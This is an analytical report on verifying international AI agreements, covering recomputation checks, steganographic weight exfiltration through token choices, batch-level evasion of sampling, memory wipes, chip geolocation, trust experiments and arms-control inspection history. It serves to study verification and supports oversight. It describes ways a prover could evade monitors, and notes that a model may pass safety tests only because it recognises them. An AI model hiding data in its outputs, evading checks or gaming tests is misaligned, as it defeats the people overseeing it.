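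One method checks only part of the computation. The prover commits to the values of all the model's units as it produced an answer. The verifier picks one output unit at random, then one of the units that fed into it, and so on back to the input. At each step, it checks that the unit's value follows from its input values and weights. Committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the proof took about 12.

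Swapping one model for another left detectable differences along every path that Anchuri and colleagues tested. They also tried to forge the internal values of Llama-2-7B, and none of the forgeries came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks. If a more careful cheat changed only one unit in a layer of 4,096, checking a single path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that security against arbitrary cheating is still partly an open problem. Each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and reveals some of the model's actual weights, so a rival that demanded thousands of proofs might learn much of the model. To prevent this, Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the method in a zero-knowledge proof, which should still be faster than proving the whole computation.

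### What the prototypes have achieved

Even when no one cheats, rerunning a model can give slightly different results because computers round their sums. Suppose a machine keeps only two significant digits and adds 1.0, 0.04 and 0.04. If it starts with 1.0, each addition rounds back down and the total is 1.0. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08, and the total rounds up to 1.1. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip and its software.

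If A accepts small differences in output as rounding error, B can hide information in them. A model often has several almost equally likely words to choose from, and B could use the choice to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that existing statistical checks would leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token (a word or part of one). At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could smuggle out 40 million bits a second. B could secretly train a model at a monitored site and send out a terabyte of weights in under three days, hidden in ordinary answers to customers.

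The best answer so far is to predict the rounding exactly. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. It matched all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared in the most complicated part of a small language model. B would not have to slow its models down, but would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together.

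This was a strong result, but the program covers only running a model, not training it, and only on NVIDIA chips. It has not yet reproduced the design that most frontier models use, in which only part of the network processes each token, though Cankaya expects it to extend to that. B would also have to avoid software that adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

The computing needed looks manageable. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 answers a day from a large model would take about three server processors, or at least 30 including the work of imitating the chips. If B falsified 0.1% of all answers, this check would have a 96% chance of catching it. But the estimate takes the 3,200 answers from only 50 batches, each a group of answers that the chips processed together. If B falsified whole batches, the chance of catching it would fall to about 5%. A could avoid this by picking its answers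 from 3,200 different batches.

Training is harder to check because each step builds on the last. Jin and colleagues divide fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, into blocks of a few layers and a few steps. The prover gives the verifier hashes of the model's state at the edges of each block, and an enclave can later recompute any block separately. On language models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, the record-keeping slowed training by 11% to 36%, depending on block size, and checking one block took between 21 seconds and two minutes. Cankaya's overview sets a target for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, so this slowdown might be unacceptable to B.

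Jin and colleagues designed their system for customers who pay a cloud company to train a model and want to check that it did so properly. These customers supply the training data and can assume that enclaves are secure, but A could do neither. Sampling is also less likely to catch a prover that needs to change only a small part of the training. In one of their examples, checking 1% of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of catching a prover that corrupted 100 of them. A prover that corrupted only one block would escape 99% of the time.

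The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose for hashing a data centre's traffic is still a design. It would also remove places where B could hide messages, by overwriting spare fields in each packet of data and sending packets on a fixed schedule. Where a field has to contain a random number, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two so that neither side could choose the result.

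The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, but other engineers have built hardware that does similar work at the higher speed. The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave the building, so somebody would have to guard against radio signals, signals sent along power lines and other hidden channels.

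Two companies are trying to combine such parts into working systems. Amodo is building a pilot that taps and recomputes the work of a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, but its account of the pilot includes no measurements. Lucid is equipping two servers, with eight H100 chips each, to support claims about where the chips are, whether they are doing the work their operator declared, and which model they have loaded. A government-funded research institute will host the servers and attack the system. Lucid will not see the attack plan in advance, and the partners have committed to publishing the results, including failures.

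This arrangement fills an important gap because, according to Lucid, Amodo's review of the field found that nobody had started red-teaming recomputation systems, and that work on securing the recomputation servers and installing taps reliably was not on track. The encouraging figures above therefore come mostly from designers testing their own work. Lucid hopes to have a red-teamed and documented system within 18 months, but describes it as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier data centre uses, and Lucid says nobody has solved the problem of scaling to 100,000. None of these projects has yet had rival governments as prover and verifier.

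### Work that B does not declare

B could also use a known data centre for secret work between declared jobs. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes one way to make this harder. A sends a machine enough random numbers to fill its entire memory, then asks for them back. If no other machine can store the numbers, the machine can return them only by overwriting everything else in its memory, including any hidden model. Amodo wants this to take minutes, not hours or days. Its first trials on H200 chips ran into practical difficulties, partly because users cannot see how the chips manage their memory. A small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe.

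For sites it doesn't know about, A needs a way to track chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses measuring how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip identifies itself with its own secret key, so a different chip could not easily answer for it. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some form of location checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

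Location checks could show that a chip was where its owner said. If a chip stopped responding, A would have reason for suspicion but would not know where to look. A US export law would also not cover chips that China made for itself, so the two countries would need a separate agreement to count those.

Counting chips also requires deciding which ones to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers agreements that set a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, and require states to verify everything above it. The paper covers specialised AI chips and does not settle whether people could also break the rules with ordinary processors or the graphics cards in home computers.

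Training models across distant sites would make the problem worse. Scher and Thiergart considered using network equipment to limit how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model across many chips normally requires them to exchange far more data than running one does, so a limit could obstruct training while still allowing models to run. The limit would be less effective if developers learned to train models across distant sites with little communication. A would then have to monitor small data centres as well as large ones.

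### What states could verify now, and in five years

The broadest assessment comes from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford. It deliberately assumes that verification will be difficult. Scattered training will work almost as well as training at one site, better methods will quickly get more out of the same chips, armed forces and spies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. The verdicts depend on the kind of agreement:

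| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
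| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limit is that a state sharing knowledge or chips has to accept the risk that the other will misuse them. The promise between A and B depends on regulating work in data centres, so by this assessment they could not verify it today but could after a few years of intense work. Harack and colleagues think A and B could do this with special-purpose devices in each data centre and one shared data centre that both sides had verified. This resembles Cankaya's design and would face many of the same engineering problems.

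Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about weapons. A data centre stays in one place, where guards can control every cable, but a drone carries its computer with it. B would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers open a drone, because they might learn how to defeat it. Even if the engineers found nothing wrong, B could install different software before a battle. Technical progress might make inspections less intrusive, but Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for such weapons to remain politically difficult.

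The case for optimism rests mainly on cryptography. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing secrets, because one side could run agreed code on its private data and prove that the result was correct. Harack and colleagues add that cryptography already lets strangers verify one another across the internet. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a customer and a bank both want their connection to be secure and each uses its own computer, whereas a country checking its rival needs evidence about a computer that the rival owns and may want to misuse. Even a perfect proof about the rival's data would not show that the rival had submitted all of it.

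Cankaya's overview gives a better reason for hope. If B wants to cheat secretly, it has to evade A's checks every time, because a single failure could expose it. In computer security, the defender is usually the one who has to succeed every time. The checks can therefore be imperfect, as long as they make any violation large enough to matter very risky. This argument is strongest for large projects that run for months in known data centres, and much weaker for hidden copies of an existing model, which need only a few chips.

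A rule can also fail to prevent the danger even if everyone obeys it. Suppose A and B limit the computing power developers may use to train a model, and each year better methods double what developers can achieve with the same computing power. After three years, a model within the limit could match one that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. A would have verified that B was complying, but the limit would no longer stop developers from building such models.

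Agreed safety tests have a different weakness in that a model may do well only because it recognises the test. A sealed cluster could rerun the test to prove that the approved model took it and that the score was genuine, but the model would probably recognise the test again.

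## Experiments and surveys: do explanations, labels and audits make people trust?

Even a flawless technical check is of little use to A unless A's officials believe the result and act on it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested how people respond to evidence about AI, mostly by describing a product to members of the public and asking how much they trust it. People usually answer by saying how confident they are that the product will work, which is different from trusting a rival to keep its word. Most of these studies also record what people say rather than what they do.

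### Explanations

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Explainability therefore accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared).

The studies' results varied more than chance would explain. The spread that Atf and Lewis report implies a true correlation of anywhere from about 0 to almost 0.4, so explanations may do nothing in some settings and a fair amount in others. A correlation also doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already like a system may find its explanations clearer.

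Who built a system can affect trust more than how well the system is explained. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which researchers and residents built a digital tool for estimating personal carbon footprints. Residents appreciated the detailed account of its data and calculations, but this did not noticeably change whether they intended to use it. They trusted the tool largely because they believed that researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had made it. A's officials would start by distrusting the system because they would know that a rival had built it.

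Atf and Lewis also cite a study of a system that judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Explanations raised people's trust in the system's predictions more for false claims than for true ones, and Atf and Lewis warn that this could lead people to rely too much on incorrect information. But the participants seem to have been rating the system's verdicts, not the claims themselves. If explanations made people more likely to trust a correct verdict that a claim was false, they helped. Comparing trust in correct and incorrect verdicts would show whether explanations led people to rely too much on the system.

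### Labels on audited products

Few consumers will read an audit report, so several researchers have tested labels that condense the result. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each chose one low-stakes AI system, such as a price comparison service, and one high-stakes system, such as a tool for medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, which a service can earn by passing an independent audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same two systems again as if each had earned it.

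Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose slightly less. By the usual standards of psychology, these effects were medium for the high-stakes systems and small for the low-stakes ones. They may be overestimates, because the same people gave both ratings and could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

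de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem in the first of their three experiments by showing the label to one group and not to another. That experiment had only 128 participants, whom the researchers recruited through social media and direct messages. Across the three experiments, labels increased both trust and the intention to use AI, and a label that listed the principles behind it had a stronger effect than a plain one. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less.

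People may take a label to mean something other than what the auditors checked. Before their survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label, which covers security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Only two said that "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected. Some worried that the label could encourage "blind trust", because it did not show how often the AI was right.

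*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) found that a label by itself can change how much people trust an AI product. The experiment showed 100 people in Germany and Austria 16 invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Twelve had a traffic-light label that rated their trustworthiness as low, intermediate or high, and four had no label. Trust, acceptance, intention to use the product and willingness to pay all rose with the rating. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust.

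Pfeuffer paired the labels with the products at random, which isolated the label's effect. Participants knew the seven criteria behind the label, but not how it combined them or what score earned a green light. A careless or dishonest auditor could therefore have produced just as much trust.

Products without a label did about as well as those with an intermediate rating, so a manufacturer that expected a red light would do better to avoid the audit. Pfeuffer's participants seem to have given silent manufacturers the benefit of the doubt, perhaps because they did not see a missing label as a refusal. In the theory of disclosure, by contrast, a wary observer treats silence as a bad sign. The result is compatible with what de Almeida and colleagues found, since an unlabelled product can lose some trust by comparison and still look better than one that has failed. If governments reacted in the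 same way, a state that turned inspectors away would lose some trust, but less than if it had been caught cheating, and it would lose the same amount whether it was cheating or honestly protecting secrets.

### A proof that changed almost nothing

Many technical schemes for checking a rival's AI end in a mathematical proof. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether a proof impresses people who cannot check it. They asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. One group had a "robo-adviser", an AI investment program, and was told nothing more about its quality. A second group learned that TÜV, an agency well known in Germany for inspecting cars, had certified the program. A third group learned that the program had passed formal verification,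 and a fourth had a certified human adviser.

Formal verification means proving that a program has some property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. For a robo-adviser, the property might be that it recommends a low-risk portfolio to every client who wants to avoid risk. Specialised software either proves this or finds a client for whom it is false.

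| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment | Share investing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-adviser, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 5.4% |
| Robo-adviser, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 6.2% |
| Robo-adviser, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 7.5% |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.1% |

The differences between the three robo-advisers in trust (p = 0.52) and average investment (p = 0.54) could easily be due to chance. Tausch and colleagues ask in their paper's full title whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", but only the higher median investment supports that idea, and they did not accept their hypothesis that better assurance would raise investment. A test better suited to the unevenly spread data also found no reliable difference (p = 0.42), and slightly more people invested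 nothing with the verified adviser.

The proof did make people feel better informed. Participants with the verified adviser rated their understanding of it at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for those who had no information about its quality, although the description contained little about how the program chose investments. An official might likewise leave a technical briefing feeling better informed but no more trusting.

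News about results mattered much more. The researchers told half the participants that the adviser had made 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed substantially between the two groups.

It is unclear why the German certificate failed when the Swiss label worked. Tausch and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that also found no effect from AI labels. One explanation suggested in that study is that a label raises trust only when trust starts below a certain level. This fits the Swiss survey, in which trust rose more for the high-stakes systems that people had doubted at first. It fits the robo-adviser experiment less well, because trust in the uncertified program was only moderate and had plenty of room to rise.

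The wording may be a better explanation. Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification did not ensure the program worked correctly, and that the proof did not ensure proper standards in its work. An honest audit report would need similar caveats, so its effect on readers might be closer to the German result than to the Swiss one.

The experiment is also a reason for caution about surveys that ask people what they value. Tausch and colleagues cite one in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said certification was very important when looking for a financial adviser. People may sincerely want a certificate and still give it little weight when deciding what to do with their money.

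### Trust in the right systems

None of these label and certificate studies could show whether people's trust was well placed, because the products were hypothetical and had no real performance to judge. To find out, researchers need a system that is sometimes wrong, so they can record how often people follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong, with and without an explanation.

Suppose a system answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If they choose the opposite answer whenever they reject its advice, they are correct 66% of the time. If an explanation raises those acceptance rates to 85% and 70%, people trust the system more but are correct only 63% of the time. If the explanation instead helped them spot mistakes, so that they accepted 85% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, they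 would be correct 83% of the time.

In a study that measured only trust, both explanations would look like successes, and the harmful one might look better because it increases overall acceptance more. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, whom Atf and Lewis quote, say that models people can understand help users work out whether trust is justified, but do not necessarily create trust and may create distrust.

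The same mistake would be more serious between A and B. In the assurance game discussed earlier, A gets 4 if both states show restraint, 3 if only A races, 2 if both race and 0 if only A shows restraint. If there is an even chance that B is complying, A will race, with an expected payoff of 2.5. If B then gives an explanation that persuades A to show restraint whether or not B is cheating, A's expected payoff falls to 2. An audit that persuaded A only when B was complying would raise it from 2.5 to 3. A survey of A's officials might still find more trust in B after the explanation than after the audit, because the explanation would persuade them even when B was cheating.

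Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to make people trust, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide whether to trust. A state that chooses what to show its rival has a reason to prefer trust enforcement. One protection against this is to let the verifier pick records at random, as in the sampling schemes described earlier.

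### When honesty lowers trust

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in the people and firms that disclose it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In one, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she had used AI for grading (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the loss of trust. Trust also fell among participants who often used AI themselves.

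Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy. Norms about AI at work are still developing, so admitting to using AI can make the work seem improper. The penalty appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, according to a summary from OBHDP (2025), the journal that published the research. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar "AI penalty" in an experiment with 547 people, who judged messages that AI had written or helped to write.

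Glessmer (2025), who writes about university teaching, compares disclosing AI use to declaring a conflict of interest. A declared conflict gives readers a real reason for caution, and lower trust in AI-assisted work could also be reasonable if that work is worse on average. But someone who uses AI without disclosing it keeps the trust that an honest colleague loses.

However, Schilke told Ober that trust falls even further when a third party exposes the use of AI. If disclosure lowers trust by 18% and exposure lowers it by 30%, staying silent loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. The 30% is invented, but the reasoning suggests that inspections could make voluntary disclosure more attractive by making exposure more likely.

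If one of B's models failed a safety test and B told A about it, A might trust B less than a third country that had reported nothing. Schilke and Reimann's explanation suggests that this penalty would be smaller if both states regarded such reports as a normal duty. Their experiments give only limited support for this, since making disclosure mandatory did not remove the penalty. In an article for the University of Arizona, they say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common.

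*Decoding Transparency* (2026), a report from the United Nations crime and justice research institute (UNICRI), is more optimistic about openness. It advises police forces to announce their uses of AI early, admit mistakes, and explain what they must keep secret and why. This advice is based mainly on interviews with 52 experts, so it is weaker evidence of how the public would react than an experiment would be. The report also cites an earlier survey in which people who trusted the authorities were more willing to accept police use of AI. As with the carbon footprint tool in Vienna, people's opinions of the institution may have shaped their opinions of the technology.

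### Trust in rival powers and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) comes closer to the case of rival states. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents also said how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.

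Jungherr and colleagues expected people who distrusted the three major powers to want more military AI, but found almost no relationship. With other attitudes held constant, each extra point of trust went with 0.02 points less support, so the most and least trusting respondents would differ by only about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. General opinions about AI mattered far more. People who saw the most benefit in AI and those who saw the least differed by about 2.7 points, while the most and least hawkish respondents differed by about one point.

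The results behind this average differed somewhat between countries. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less were slightly more supportive of military AI. In the United States and the United Kingdom, people who trusted the United States more were more supportive, perhaps because they thought AI would strengthen a power they approved of. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country.

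Jungherr and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and the effects are small. Based on the German figures, if an agreement with Russia raised Germans' trust in Russia by three points, their support for military AI would fall by only about 0.1 points. Even this estimate makes the generous assumption that trust drives support and not the reverse.

The survey also found that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. They may fear AI because they think it is powerful, and want their own armed forces to have it because they expect rivals to have it. If so, publishing alarming facts about a rival's AI could increase support for an arms race. But a high risk rating may mean only that a person thinks AI will have large effects, good and bad, and the survey results are consistent with both interpretations.

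People with more confidence in international rules also tended to support military AI more, again contrary to what the researchers expected. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and the rest was among people within the same country.

These results are weak evidence of how the public would react to an inspection agreement. The survey included no question about one, and someone could support military AI and still want a rival to let inspectors in.

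### From consumers to officials judging an adversary

The consumer experiments are a poor guide to how A's officials would judge B, mainly because B may be trying to fool them. A participant who reads that TÜV has certified a robo-adviser has little reason to suspect that the certificate is forged or that the company prepared a special version for the inspectors. A's officials would have to consider both possibilities, and they might become more suspicious if B's explanation seemed too good.

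Trust in a label also depends on trust in whoever awards it. Scharowski and colleagues call certifying organisations "trust surrogates" because consumers who cannot judge the AI can rely on the certifier's judgement. Their interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) likewise argues that audits contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. Two rival governments would find it harder to agree on an organisation that meets these conditions than Swiss consumers would find it to imagine one.

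A's officials would learn less from experience than consumers do. People changed their opinion of the robo-adviser when they learned whether it had made money, but A may see no difference between a year in which B complied and one in which B cheated successfully. A might get its first clear evidence of cheating only after B had gained a dangerous lead.

A's cryptographers can check a mathematical proof that a bank's customer cannot, so the robo-adviser result may understate how much a proof could increase a government's trust. But A's ministers would still have to take the cryptographers' word for it. Greater expertise might not make A more trusting, either. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 55% of the American AI experts questioned had little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the general public.

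A more useful experiment would put American and Chinese officials, along with experienced weapons inspectors, through a series of simulated inspections. In each round, one team would play a state that had promised to hold back untested models, and the organisers would secretly assign that team at random to comply or cheat. The other team would receive one of four kinds of evidence, also chosen at random: the first team's own explanation, a neutral auditor's report, a cryptographic proof, or its own inspectors' findings.

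Each official on the second team would estimate the probability that the host was complying, both before and after seeing the evidence. The team would then choose between restraint and racing, with real money at stake in place of national security. Good evidence would raise the estimates for honest hosts and lower them for cheats. Evidence that raised both equally would persuade officials without helping them tell the two apart. Interviews afterwards could explore why officials changed their minds, including whether a host's openness or friendliness had influenced them more than the evidence.

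Suppose one kind of evidence led 40% of teams facing an honest host to choose restraint, and another led 60%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 97 independent decisions for each kind of evidence. There are few suitable officials, so each team would probably have to play several rounds, and the analysis would have to account for correlation between decisions by the same team.

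The experiment could also separate trust from reliance. In an extra round, the organisers would announce that there would be no inspections and that neither side would ever learn what the other had done. If teams that had seen good evidence in earlier rounds went back to racing, they had been relying on the inspections. If they continued to show restraint, and said they expected the other side to do the same, the inspections might have helped create trust.

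## What arms control inspections did for trust

For most of the period from 1988 to 2020, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspected each other's nuclear missile sites. Few rivals have opened such sensitive places to each other for so long, so their experience is probably the best guide to what inspections might do for trust between other rivals.

### At the factory gates

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. One difficult place to check was a missile factory in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, so the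 Soviets might have shipped an SS-20 in a canister meant for an SS-25. One of the few differences was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories, day and night, for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the fence but not enter the factory. At Votkinsk, the Americans could weigh, measure and X-ray any railcar big and heavy enough to hold an SS-20. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile and look inside its open canister. If 80 canisters left in a year and 10 held SS-20s, eight random openings would have about a 67% chance of exposing at least one, even if the X-rays missed them all.

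The Soviets received similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The United States offered this plant for reciprocity, since it had no factory with the same problem as Votkinsk. At first, the Soviet inspectors used a measuring tape and a rod to check whether any large cargo matched the dimensions of a Pershing II's first stage.

Both hosts also limited what inspectors saw outside working hours. A nurse who served at Votkinsk recalled that 30 people lived on about 2.5 acres, had to ask a day in advance to leave, and always had an escort. In Utah, the Soviet inspectors spoke at local clubs and attended sports events, but could not visit private homes.

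The worst dispute came in March 1990, over the American X-ray machine. Soviet officials had raised concerns about its safety, operating procedures and the storage of its magnetic tapes, and did not accept that it was ready. When a missile left the factory on 1 March, they refused to let the Americans scan it. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar in the American compound, but on 9 March the Soviets removed it and sent out two more missiles without scans. But they opened the first canister at the American commander's request, and inspectors measured the other railcars by hand. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes, and the machine was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

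By the time inspections ended on 31 May 2001, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) reports that the Americans had carried out 851 inspections and the Soviets and Russians 540. The inspectors at Votkinsk had good evidence that no SS-20s were leaving that factory, and could presumably count the SS-25s that were, but they learned nothing directly about what other factories were making.

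The ban itself had no end date, but it did not last. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to be tested from fixed launchers. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test looked permissible, but by combining them Russia was able to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

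Russia denied breaking the treaty and asked how the United States had detected the tests. Russia could have learned from a full answer how to hide its next missile, so the trade-off between transparency and security affected the verifier too. In December 2018, Russia refused to let the Americans inspect the 9M729 missile, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear* (2018). The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

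### Trying out the methods together

Rivals can also test inspection methods before agreeing to use them. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure the explosions and left the treaty unratified. The Americans favoured a cable buried near the bomb, which recorded the shock wave but required access to the test site. The Soviets favoured seismometers, which could work from far away.

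The two governments settled the matter with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each side exploded a nuclear device at its own test site, in Nevada in August and near Semipalatinsk in September, while scientists from both countries measured the yield. Soviet and American technicians had worked together in Nevada since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. Comparing the measurements let negotiators agree on a verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in 1990, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* recounts.

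The experiment settled a real technical disagreement, but it took place because both governments wanted to settle it. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) also finds, from disputes under several treaties, that technical solutions can make political solutions easier but work best when both sides want to avoid a quarrel.

A trial in the Black Sea in July 1989 had less effect. Soviet scientists and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged for American physicists to hold a radiation detector over a missile launcher on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. The detector picked up the uranium and plutonium in a nuclear warhead, and a Soviet instrument in a helicopter detected the warhead from tens of metres away. The results suggested that inspectors could check limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea. But the American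 government had not sponsored the trial, and its navy did not want inspectors on its ships. In 1991, the two governments declared limits on these missiles without any inspections. Even a successful method may also show a rival too much, because detailed radiation readings can reveal something about a warhead's design.

### Refusals and collapses

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In the 1990s, member states began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and laboratory visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and security secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the American refusal to concern about proprietary information. If both objections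 were sound, the visits would have been too weak to find a hidden weapons laboratory but intrusive enough to expose an honest company's work. B's AI companies might object to inspections for the same reasons.

The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed planes carrying agreed types of cameras over one another's territory. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left a year later, after failing to get assurances that the United States' allies would not share their pictures with it. Both countries had their own spy satellites, so losing the flights mattered less to them than to smaller members that had none.

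New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count the warheads on it. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. In 2011, each side made all 18 visits it was allowed.

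The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia barred inspectors, saying that sanctions kept its own inspectors from reaching American sites. The United States denied this. Russia then refused to reschedule a meeting of the commission that handled such disputes, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, which also ended its data exchanges. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not certify that Russia was complying.

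Russia does not seem to have used the inspectors' absence to expand its nuclear arsenal quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites State Department findings that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above the limits, although it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. American officials based these findings on satellites and other intelligence, not inspections.

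New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification, but the United States gave no formal reply, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). In November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen to hold talks on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement included no steps towards limiting weapons.

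### Who inspects

These cases mostly involve two countries, while an AI agreement might need many. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international organisation in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. International organisations were also eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that send back data continuously.

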